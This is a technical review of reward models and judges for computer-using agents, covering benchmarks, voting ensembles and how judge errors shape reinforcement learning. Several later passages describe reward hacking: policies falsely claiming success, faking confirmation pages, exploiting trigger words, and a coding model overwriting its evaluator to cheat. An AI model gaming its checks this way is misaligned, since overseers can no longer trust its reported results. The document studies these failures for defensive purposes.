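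The reviewer mainly makes the system stricter. Without it, accuracy falls by only 1.1 points, but precision drops from 92.8% to 85.7% while success recall rises from 82.3% to 88.4%. Without the judge, a run passes only if every selected step succeeded, and the system accepts just 5% of real successes because agents often make a mistake and recover.

Checking every step instead of selected ones lowers accuracy by 4.7 points and precision by 13.1 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many trivial successful steps, which make the one decisive failure easier to overlook. This may also explain why OSReward's judges didn't improve when they received more screenshots, since extra evidence seems to help only if the system can identify what is relevant in it.

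OS-Themis does less well on AgentRewardBench. With Qwen3-VL-235B, its precision is 76.1%, higher than the 69.8% of the best judge in the original study, but it accepts only 54.4% of the successful runs. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 74%, compared with about 85% for a single prompt to GPT-4o. Li and colleagues attribute the low recall partly to the benchmark's small share of successes, but that share doesn't affect recall by itself. Their other explanation is more plausible, that many of the successful runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and contain actions without the written reasoning that OS-Themis expects as input.

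An average verdict takes 14 model calls, about 165,000 input tokens and just under two minutes. A developer with a limited budget could use a large model for only one role. When all four roles used an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 79.4%. Upgrading only the verifier or only the judge to the 235-billion-parameter model raised it to about 82.5%, while upgrading only the reviewer made no difference.

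### Voting and abstaining

Several judges can vote on a run, and the system can decline to decide when they disagree. The unanimous ensemble in *CUARewardBench* uses three judges: Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict prompt, GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt, and GLM-4.5V with the relaxed prompt. It accepts or rejects a run only when all three agree. The following counts are derived from the published percentages.

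| Votes | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 79 | 9 | 88 |
| All three reject | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| The judges disagree | 54 | 40 | 94 |
| Total | 139 | 133 | 272 |

This gives a precision of 89.8% (79 of 88) and a negative predictive value of 93.3% (84 of 90). Both are higher than the 82.9% and 77.6% that GLM-4.5V gets with the strict prompt alone. But the ensemble decides only 178 of the 272 runs, about 65%.

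The strict and relaxed prompts complement each other. A run that passes two strict judges will usually pass a relaxed one too, so adding a relaxed judge has little effect on acceptances, but it makes rejections more accurate. The two strict judges together reject 114 runs, 18 of them wrongly. Adding the relaxed judge withdraws 24 of those rejections, 12 of which were wrong.

Most of the benefit disappears when the ensemble must also decide the runs on which its judges disagree. With majority voting, the same three judges are 83.1% accurate on the full set, only slightly better than GLM-4.5V alone with the relaxed prompt (82.0%). The majority is right on only about two thirds of the 94 runs where they disagree. The ensemble therefore improves accuracy mainly by identifying the runs that are easy to judge.

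This method is useful when runs are plentiful. A developer would need about 1,530 runs and 4,600 verdicts to get 1,000 decided runs. But the decided runs are probably easier than the rest, and *CUARewardBench* acknowledges that the filter might systematically discard valuable examples. The method also leaves a much larger share undecided when it judges individual steps. A similar ensemble has a precision of 81.7% on steps but decides only about 45% of the labelled ones.

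Stronger judges also gain little from voting. On OSReward, a majority vote among the top three judges beats the best single judge by only about one point. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The actual figure is closer to 91%, because the judges tend to fail on the same runs.

The agreement between judges supports this explanation. If two top judges are each about 90% accurate, their kappa of about 0.71 implies that both are wrong on roughly 3% of runs, three times as often as they would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

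Sun and colleagues also calculate that for 99% of the runs, at least one judge in their pool is right. They conclude that the correct verdict is nearly always available and the difficulty is knowing which judge to trust. The 99% figure is weak evidence for this, because a program that accepts every run and another that rejects every run would together reach 100% without examining any of them. A pool that mixes lenient and strict judges will get close to 100% for the same reason.

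Letting a single judge reason for longer doesn't solve the problem either. Of the judges Sun and colleagues tested this way, the weakest gained a few points and the strongest gained almost nothing.

### Training on judgments that other models agree on

Voting barely improves the verdicts on a fixed set of runs, but it can select training data, because a developer can discard the disputed runs. Sun and colleagues used this method to train OS-Shepherd. They collected about 322,000 verdicts from strong judges given different numbers of screenshots. They kept a run only if its verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed with the majority. About 85% of the runs passed.

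The resulting training set has about 97,000 samples. Each contains a judge's verdict and written reasoning, so the model learns to imitate both. Most of the reasoning comes from one strong judge, because mixing styles freely had made early training unstable.

Sun and colleagues first trained the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate the samples. They then found false successes that the model judged correctly on only some attempts, and used reinforcement learning to make the correct verdicts more likely.

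| Model | Success recall, full set | Failure recall, full set | Success recall, Hard | Failure recall, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

On OSReward-Hard, training the smaller model raised failure recall from 14.1% to 57.6% but lowered success recall from 97.7% to 66.3%. The trained model caught about 86 more of the 198 failures and wrongly rejected about 27 more of the 86 successes. Accuracy on this subset rose by 21 points, but balanced accuracy rose by only 6. Much of the accuracy gain therefore came from greater strictness, which raises accuracy here because most of the runs failed. The gain in balanced accuracy is still real, and on the full set it was 7 points.

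Sun and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with those of the scripts in three benchmarks that were not in the training data. The OS-Shepherd models were the best open-weight judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and they scored in the same range as the leading commercial judges on WebArena. On all three benchmarks, OS-Shepherd-9B beat every general open-weight model in the comparison, including one about 44 times its size.

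Training seems to affect judgments on unfamiliar tasks mainly by making the model stricter. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than the general Qwen judges. On WebArena, where most runs fail, the untrained base model was so lenient that it scored below a program that rejects every run. Sun and colleagues report that training changed the balance between false positives and false negatives, while balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat. That helps a developer who mainly wants to avoid false positives, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to judge unfamiliar tasks better.

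Agreement filtering still lets some wrong labels through, because judges sometimes all make the same mistake. It also removes the disputed runs, which are probably the ones a reward model could learn the most from. The second stage partly makes up for this by concentrating on cases that are difficult for the model, but the published results don't show how much that stage contributed to the transfer.

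Most of the cost comes before the model is used. At GPT-5.5's average price on OSReward, 322,000 verdicts would cost about $14,000. Once in use, OS-Shepherd-9B is more than 30 times cheaper per verdict than GPT-5.5, so a lab that needs millions of verdicts quickly recovers the initial cost. The data and models are also public, so other labs don't have to repeat the work.

### Training on video

ExeVRM, which Song and colleagues trained on about 53,000 videos of runs, doesn't receive the agent's own account of a run. A false claim of success in the agent's reasoning therefore can't mislead the model, and it can judge any agent regardless of how that agent records its thoughts and actions.

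A long video of detailed screenshots exceeds what the model can process at once. Lowering the resolution would blur the small text and icons that often decide the outcome, so Song and colleagues instead divide each screenshot into patches and discard the uninformative ones in two ways.

The first method joins neighbouring patches that look alike and drops large uniform areas, such as an empty desktop background. The second compares each patch with the last version kept at the same screen position and drops it if the two are very similar, so an unchanged toolbar is kept only once. If the patch has changed enough, the method keeps it and compares later patches with it. This way, the method eventually detects a slow change even if each step is tiny.

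ExeVRM scores 84.7% accuracy on ExeVR-Bench, compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. It leads because it accepts 87.7% of successful runs, compared with 74.7% for Seed-2.0 Pro and 66.5% for GPT-5.2. About half of the test runs are failures, which implies that ExeVRM wrongly accepts about 18% of failures and Seed-2.0 Pro about 14%. ExeVRM is therefore more lenient than Seed-2.0 Pro, whereas training made OS-Shepherd stricter than its base model.

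The result doesn't show that leaving out the text helps, because ExeVRM's training data also resembled the test, and general judges on OSReward did worse without the text. A fairer comparison would train two versions of the model on the same runs, one with the agent's actions and one without.

### Inspecting the machine

Sometimes no screenshot shows the evidence needed to judge a task. In one task, an agent had to compress a picture to under 600 KB in GIMP, but the screenshots didn't show the file size. More screenshots or more votes can't supply it, and a model trained on such runs could at best learn to guess it from the export settings. A verifier with access to the machine can read the file size directly.

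ProRe, VAGEN and VeriCUA are reward systems that do this kind of checking. In ProRe, a reasoning model decides what still needs to be checked and sends other agents to check it. VAGEN gives a verifier agent tools to investigate the environment. VeriCUA, published in October 2026, checks each requirement on the screen or in the underlying files.

Active checking can correct a reward model that would otherwise reject a success or accept a failure. For example, it can confirm that a compressed picture is small enough, or show that a document that looks finished was never saved.

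Verification can take machine time as well as model calls. OS-Themis works from the recording, so the machine can start the next task before the verdict is ready. An active verifier needs the machine, or an exact copy, to stay as the agent left it. It must also avoid changing what it checks. For example, if it closes an unsaved document and chooses "save" in the dialog box, it has completed the task for the agent.

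A benchmark of recorded runs can't fully test active verifiers, because the machines no longer exist. On OSReward or CUARewardBench, an active verifier would have to judge from the screenshots like any other reward model, so its score wouldn't reflect its ability to inspect the machine. Storing a copy of each machine after the run would help with desktop and phone tasks, but it wouldn't preserve a live website, where the order or booking exists on a company's server.

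The labels would also cause a problem. If the annotators saw a finished document and labelled the run a success, a verifier that correctly found no saved file would be marked wrong. A fair test would need people or reliable scripts to check the files as well, while the machine was still available.

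## What do a reward model's errors do to training?

Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate failed attempts that the reward model wrongly marks as successful. In reinforcement learning, random errors can average out, so they mainly slow training. But if the errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn to trigger them, and its reward then rises while its real success rate stalls or falls.

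Most of the evidence comes from language models trained on maths and coding problems, where researchers can add known kinds of error to a reliable checker and measure the effect on training. Computer-using agents have much longer runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

### Filtered fine-tuning

In filtered fine-tuning, the share of bad examples in the training set depends on the reward model's precision on the policy's own runs, which is partly why Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main metric. With the strict prompt in *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V-106B accepted 77.0% of successful runs and rejected 83.5% of failed ones. At those rates, if a policy succeeds 10% of the time, about two thirds of the runs in its training set would be failures.

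Such a training set is still better than an unfiltered one. If the policy learned to reproduce exactly the mix of accepted runs, its success rate would rise from 10% to 34%. Each round would multiply the odds of success by about 4.7, so the success rate would reach 71% after the second round and 92% after the third.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats all tasks as equally hard and all failed runs as equally likely to be accepted. On a task that the policy never completes, every accepted run is a failure, and the rejected runs that failed in the same way don't offset those errors.

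### The reward gap in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected runs, so the calculation is different. Let s be the success recall and f the failure recall, and suppose that the chance of an error depends only on whether the run truly succeeded. A successful run then earns an average reward of s, and a failed run earns 1 − f. The gap between them is

J = s − (1 − f) = s + f − 1

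For GLM-4.5V, J is 0.770 + 0.835 − 1, or 0.605. J, also called Youden's index, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it is zero for a reward model with a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the same result as a straight line:

average reward = (1 − f) + J × R*

Here R* is 1 for a true success and 0 for a true failure. With GLM-4.5V, a policy's average reward is therefore 0.165 plus 0.605 times its success rate. The constant doesn't affect how runs rank, and the policy can only increase its average reward by succeeding more often. The learning signal keeps its direction but shrinks to about 60% of its full size.

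Suppose the policy attempts a task 16 times and has a 10% chance of success each time. The table shows averages over many such groups of 16 attempts.

| Runs | Number | Accepted | Average reward | Compared with the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.770 | +0.545 |
| True failures | 14.4 | 2.4 | 0.165 | −0.061 |
| All | 16 | 3.6 | 0.226 | 0 |

The reward model accepts twice as many failures as successes, and filtered fine-tuning would train the agent to imitate both. In reinforcement learning, the 12 rejected failures outweigh the 2.4 accepted ones, so training discourages failure on average. The values in the table's last column are 0.605 times the +0.9 and −0.1 that a perfect reward model would give.

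The two uses can therefore favour different reward models. GLM-4.5V has lower precision with the relaxed prompt than with the strict one, but a slightly larger gap, at 0.635. The 0.03 difference is too small to matter on 272 runs, but it shows that a stricter reward model isn't automatically better for reinforcement learning.

### How group normalisation changes the result

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

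J / σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of runs that the reward model accepts. This holds for large groups.

Errors change σ as well as J. At a success rate of 10%, a perfect reward model would accept 10% of runs, giving a σ of 0.3 and an advantage gap of 3.3. GLM-4.5V would accept 22.6%, giving a σ of 0.42 and an advantage gap of 1.4. That is 43% of the gap under a perfect model, compared with the 60% expected from J alone. At a success rate of 50%, about 61% of the gap remains, so the same errors reduce the training signal more for a weak policy.

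In this model, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that errors change how fast the policy learns but not the level it finally reaches, and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps required. However, a real training run has a limited budget, so a policy that learns more slowly may finish with a lower score.

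At a success rate of 10%, about 19% of groups of 16 runs contain no success. A perfect reward model would give every run in such a group a reward of 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from that group.

GLM-4.5V would accept at least one run in about 94% of these groups. If it accepts exactly one, that failed run gets an advantage of about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of 16 with yes-or-no rewards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal, but it would keep this one.

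These false signals cancel out over many groups if every failure is equally likely to be wrongly rewarded, but they add up if the reward model rewards one kind of failure more often than others. This is a particular concern on tasks that the policy can't do yet, where no group contains a success. CUARewardBench leaves out such tasks, so it can't measure this effect.

Using known error rates to correct the rewards, by subtracting 1 − f and dividing by J, has no effect in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any such change. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and weight the runs directly. In their "forward correction", an accepted run gets a weight equal to the false negative rate, and a rejected run gets that rate minus one.

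With GLM-4.5V, those weights would be 0.23 and −0.77. The average weight would be zero for true successes and −0.605 for true failures, so training would work entirely by discouraging failures. This method needs only the false negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by having a second model recheck some rejected answers.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python code while they flipped some of the rewards. As predicted, the model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative.

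But the errors also lowered the final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, reports that the model in this experiment reached 20.8 with clean rewards. With a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So J alone doesn't determine the result, and false positives seem to be somewhat worse.

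Other experiments suggest that some models can still learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, which corresponds to a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard maths test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

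When a model improves a lot despite heavy noise in its rewards, some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format rather than learning to solve harder problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a maths model on reference answers that were all wrong. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

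Zhu and Kang also found that a dataset of supposedly wrong answers, which other researchers had used as evidence that models can learn from bad labels, contained at least 16% correct ones. With those removed, models trained on the wrong answers scored 9 percentage points lower than models trained on clean data. The gap grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

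They found similar losses with natural errors. They had to correct the reference answers to 372 of 600 sampled database questions. Models trained on the original answers were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A wrong reference answer affects every attempt at its question, much as a reward model that misunderstands an instruction may misjudge every run of that task.

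Evidence is mixed on whether a better algorithm can compensate for these errors. Zhu and Kang found that five modified algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, did no better than plain GRPO when half of the answers were wrong.

Cai and colleagues got much better results in their own tests. In one, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats but 45% in others. Training without a correction lowered a small model's average maths score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The results may differ because the correction relies on a stable error rate, whereas wrong reference answers cause errors on some questions but not others.

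This test also shows that a positive J does not guarantee that training will improve the model. J was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others, yet uncorrected training made the model worse.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if its probability depends on something about the run or task other than the true outcome. For example, a reward model might be more likely to accept a failed run when the agent claims success, as judges often seem to be. The policy can then earn more reward by claiming success.

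In a hypothetical example, two reward models judge the same policy, which succeeds in 10% of its runs and claims success in half of the runs that fail.

| Kind of run | Share of runs | Accepted by model A | Accepted by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 10% | 77% | 77% |
| Failure with a claim of success | 45% | 16.5% | 33% |
| Failure without such a claim | 45% | 16.5% | 0% |

On these runs, the two models have the same accuracy, precision, success recall and failure recall, so a benchmark with this mix of runs would rank them equally. If the policy starts to claim success every time but gets no better at the tasks, its average reward stays at 0.226 with model A but rises to 0.374 with model B.

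A developer who saw only the reward from model B might think the policy had improved a lot. With the original mix of failures, the success rate would have to rise from 10% to about 35% to increase the reward by as much. Model B's failure recall has dropped from 83.5% to 67%, and its precision from 34% to 21%. Reporting failure recall separately for failures with and without a claim of success would show the difference between the two models.

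Model B still gives true successes more reward than false claims, so training still favors real success. The problem is worse if the model accepts some trick more often than real success. Suppose model B accepted 90% of failed runs that displayed a fake confirmation page. A policy that found this trick would earn more reward by faking the page than by completing the task.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used continuous scores to study reward over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps gaining reward from an imperfect reward model while its true quality stops improving or declines. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments with yes-or-no verdicts in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They chose sums of decimal numbers because a program can check these perfectly, then added different errors to the checker and trained two small language models.

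| Error added to the checker | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors at a moderate rate | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

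The false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. With the near-correct answers, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rewards were then equal, so the models had little left to learn from.

The two trigger words affected accuracy differently because they changed the models' behaviour in different ways. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%. With "python" as the trigger, the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a perfect checker.

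This collapse happened even though the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues attribute the outcomes to how often the trigger appears at first and how much more reward answers containing it earn than other answers. A trigger word that earned a reward only half the time wasn't exploited. The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of what happens during training.

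The most common mistake of judges in OSReward is to accept a run that stopped before the task was complete, which resembles accepting near-correct sums. If a judge accepts a cereal run that ends at the cart as readily as one that places the order, the policy gets no extra reward for completing the checkout. By analogy with the sums, the policy would probably get close to finishing its tasks and then stop improving, but this is only a prediction, because an unfinished purchase differs in many ways from a slightly wrong number.

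A policy can find weaknesses in a language model judge without help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of a policy's answers turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Egashira and colleagues summarise work by Huang and colleagues, who found that checkers based on language models were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of maths answers, but were easier to exploit and led to worse policies after training.

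An agent that controls a computer may also be able to change the evidence used to judge it. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a coding model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. This is a reason to keep a verifier's code and reference files out of the agent's reach when the verifier inspects the machine the agent worked on.

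### When the policy's runs change

A benchmark measures errors on a fixed set of runs, but a policy in training keeps producing new kinds, so the reward model's accuracy can change even if the policy isn't exploiting it. As the policy improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and its remaining failures are harder to detect.

OSReward suggests how large this effect could be. Claude Opus 4.8 has a J of about 0.80 on the full set but only 0.39 on OSReward-Hard. If a policy's runs became as hard to judge as those in OSReward-Hard, the reward gap would halve without any change to the judge. GPT-5.2's gap on the hard runs is only 0.08, so it would give almost no useful signal there.

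Precision could rise at the same time, because a better policy succeeds more often. With its recalls from the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 would have a precision of 48% on a policy that succeeds 10% of the time. With its recalls from the hard subset, its precision would be 70% on a policy that succeeds half the time. A developer who tracked only precision would not notice that the learning signal had weakened.

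Gupta and Joshi report a more direct example from outside computer use. A checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. With a failure recall of 17%, a checker must accept more than 83% of correct answers to keep J above zero. Their checker also rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter, so it withheld rewards mainly where successes were rare and most valuable.

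These figures come from comparing different models, and Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured how often exploitable false positives appear as a policy trains. *CUARewardBench* also leaves open whether its ensemble of judges is equally reliable at every stage of training. To find out, a developer would have to label new runs at several points during training, including some that the reward model rejected, because accepted runs alone aren't enough to calculate its recall on either successful or failed runs.

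### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still make training slow if it gives them all nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. Their result depends on the reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of a policy's likely answers are. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

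They tested the theory by training a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of human preferences as the ground truth. One of the reward models they compared ranked all answers exactly as the ground truth did, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11. Five others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the chatbot's own answers correctly, but their scores had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The chatbot improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones.

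After one pass through the training data, the true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. The comparison covered only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because with an inaccurate reward model the true improvement levels off sooner and can reverse.

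The variance of yes-or-no verdicts is q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of runs accepted. It is low when the reward model accepts or rejects almost everything, even though the scores themselves can't be compressed into a narrow range. On OSReward, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successes and 53.7% of failures. If a policy succeeded 90% of the time, Qwen3-VL-30B would accept every run in about 45% of groups of 16, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups under GRPO. With a perfect reward model, this would happen in only 19% of groups.

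GRPO should reduce the problem for graded scores, such as a process score between 0 and 1, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. But it also enlarges differences that are only noise, so two equally bad runs with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 could get very different advantages.

The variance also depends on the policy. A strict reward model might reject every run of a weak policy but separate the good and bad runs of a stronger one, while a lenient reward model might accept every run of the stronger policy but separate those of the weak one. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward. A single ranking of reward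 models therefore can't show which is best for training each policy.

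## Does a higher benchmark score produce a better agent?

In the clearest comparison so far, the reward model with the highest benchmark score trained the best agents, but the other three models' scores were poor predictors of how good their agents would be. Two of the three differed by 18 percentage points in accuracy but trained equally good agents on average. Another pair had nearly the same accuracy, but their agents differed by more than three points.

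To test directly whether a higher benchmark score produces a better agent, researchers would train copies of one policy on the same tasks with the same algorithm and change only the reward model. They would know each reward model's score on a common benchmark beforehand, and would evaluate the trained agents with scripts or people not involved in the training. Many published results instead compare an agent before and after training. An improvement shows that the reward model was useful, but not that a higher-scoring one would have been more useful.

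### Four reward models on phone tasks

Li and colleagues came close to running this test with OS-Themis, their milestone-checking system. They trained two policies, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with GRPO on 96 phone tasks that a larger model had written. Each policy made four attempts at every task, with up to 50 steps per attempt.

They compared four sources of reward. Two were versions of OS-Themis, one built on a small model and the other on a large one. The third was ZeroGUI, which judges a run from its last two screenshots. The fourth was the reward model from *SEAgent* (2025), a project in which an agent teaches itself to use unfamiliar software. AndroidWorld's own scripts then measured the share of its phone tasks that each agent completed.

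| Reward model | Accuracy on OGRBench | Accuracy on OGRBench's Android runs | 4B agent on AndroidWorld | 8B agent on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 61.8% | 55.9% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI, Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.6% | 82.5% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.4% | 85.6% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.0% | 92.3% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

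The larger version of OS-Themis had the highest accuracy and trained the best agent from each policy. The ranking below it is less consistent. Agents trained with SEAgent's reward model beat those trained with ZeroGUI by 1.7 points on the smaller policy and lost by 1.7 points on the larger one, so the two tied at an average of 48.9%.

ZeroGUI and the smaller OS-Themis have almost the same accuracy on OGRBench, and they differ by no more than about 1.5 points in precision and success recall. But agents trained with the smaller OS-Themis scored 3.3 points higher on average than those trained with ZeroGUI. The larger OS-Themis is 8.6 points more accurate than the smaller one, but agents trained with it scored only about 0.9 points higher on average.

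One reason is that OGRBench averages over five platforms, while the agents trained only on phones. On the benchmark's 188 Android runs, the smaller OS-Themis has 92.8% precision, compared with 79.3% for ZeroGUI. ZeroGUI recognises more of the successful runs (90% versus 79%), but it accepts about 26% of the failures, compared with 7% for OS-Themis. A developer training a phone agent would therefore have learned more from the Android score than from the overall one.

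The Android score doesn't explain the tie between ZeroGUI and SEAgent's reward model. SEAgent's model is so strict that it accepts only 18% of the successful Android runs and 3% of the failures. Suppose a policy succeeds in 45% of its attempts and all tasks are equally hard. SEAgent's model would then reject all four attempts in about 65% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those verdicts. With ZeroGUI, all four verdicts would be the same in only about 13% of groups.

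ZeroGUI's false positives may have done enough harm to cancel out this advantage. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) lists SEAgent's reward model among the process reward models, which give signals step by step, so an experiment with one verdict per run may not show it at its best.

Chance could also explain the tie. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so 1.7 points is about two tasks. Li and colleagues report one score for each combination of policy and reward model and don't estimate how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. Across the four reward models, OGRBench accuracy correlates at 0.49 with the 4B agent's gains and at 0.92 with the 8B agent's gains. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, because with only four data points a correlation has to exceed 0.95.

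Some of the gains may come from learning to format output correctly rather than from the verdicts. All the agents also received a penalty of −1 for output in the wrong format, and an agent that writes valid commands more often will complete more tasks. The experiment has no control group trained with only this penalty, so ZeroGUI's gain of 0.8 points on the smaller policy, and perhaps SEAgent's 2.5, could come mostly from better formatting. The differences between reward models are more informative than the gains over the untrained policies, because every agent trained with the same penalty.

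This setting favoured OGRBench. Its Android runs come from AndroidWorld, where Li and colleagues also tested the trained agents, and some of its runs are by the same two policies before training. A benchmark built from other tasks and agents would probably predict the results less well.

### Training on more tasks

The 10.3% improvement in Li and colleagues' abstract is in percentage points and comes from a separate experiment. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 1,024 tasks instead of 96, with the larger OS-Themis as the reward model, and the agent's AndroidWorld score rose from 45.3% to 55.6%. The agent had gained 6.0 points with the same reward model and 96 tasks.

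The scripts confirmed this improvement, so the agent hadn't merely learned to get high rewards from OS-Themis. But this experiment didn't include a competing reward model, so it doesn't show whether ZeroGUI would also have benefited from more tasks. The gap between OS-Themis and ZeroGUI might grow with longer training, because the policy would have more time to exploit the weaker reward model's mistakes. It might instead shrink if the weaker model mainly slows learning.

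Li and colleagues also tracked the agents' scores on a small set of validation tasks during the first experiment. The scores fluctuated considerably, which the researchers attribute to the small number of tasks and to chance differences between attempts. The result of comparing two reward models at a single point in training could therefore depend on which point is chosen.

### Filtering runs before fine-tuning

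The link between a reward model's accuracy and its training value should be simpler in filtered fine-tuning, because the policy imitates a fixed set of accepted runs. Li and colleagues collected 15,110 runs on Android and filtered them separately with DigiRL, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis, the three methods they compared on OGRBench.

Fine-tuning on the runs that OS-Themis accepted improved the 4B policy by 6.9 points on AndroidWorld and the 8B policy by 5.0. Both gains were clearly larger than those from the other two filters. OS-Themis is also the most accurate of the three on OGRBench, so the benchmark correctly predicted the best filter.

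Fine-tuning on all 15,110 runs made both policies worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the raw data. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, even fine-tuning on unfiltered runs had helped somewhat.

The three filters would also have kept different amounts of data. The table shows what would happen to the 15,110 runs if 45% were successful and each filter had the same error rates as on OGRBench's Android runs.

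| Filter | Runs kept | Share of kept runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| DigiRL, Qwen3-VL-235B | about 9,900 | 40% |
| ZeroGUI, Qwen3-VL-235B | about 8,200 | 26% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | about 5,900 | 9% |

If these estimates are roughly right, OS-Themis produced the best agents from the smallest training set. This would support the view that precision matters more than quantity when runs are plentiful. With only a few hundred runs, a filter that discards many good ones might do worse.

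### A comparison on desktop tasks

In *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the reward model for a desktop agent. Their verifier has the same name as the VeriCUA described earlier, which a different team built. One model lists what to check and decides when there is enough evidence, and a second model operates the machine to gather it. For example, if the agent had to add notes to every slide, the verifier can reject the run after finding one slide without notes.

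Researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks. They varied only the reward source, keeping the tasks, number of runs and training settings the same. They also measured how often each source agreed with OSWorld's scripts on a separate set of 414 runs.

| Reward source | Agreement with OSWorld's scripts |
|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 71.5% |
| VeriCUA with an untrained judge | 73.7% |
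| VeriCUA with a trained judge | 82.0% |

Rewards from the trained verifier raised the agent's Pass@4 (the share of tasks it completes at least once in four attempts) by 3.21 points overall. The gain was 5.40 points on 74 tasks involving several applications, none of which the agent had trained on. Wang and colleagues conclude that better rewards train better agents.

The gain extended to a kind of task that was absent from training, which is good evidence that the agent learned something general from the rewards. But the percentages correspond to a difference of only nine tasks out of 280, four of them among the 74 harder tasks. Repeating the training could change the result by several tasks.

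The experiment also effectively compares only two levels of accuracy, because two of its three reward sources differ by only about 2 points in agreement. Three sources can be ranked in only six ways, so the agents' ranking would match the benchmark's one time in six by chance.

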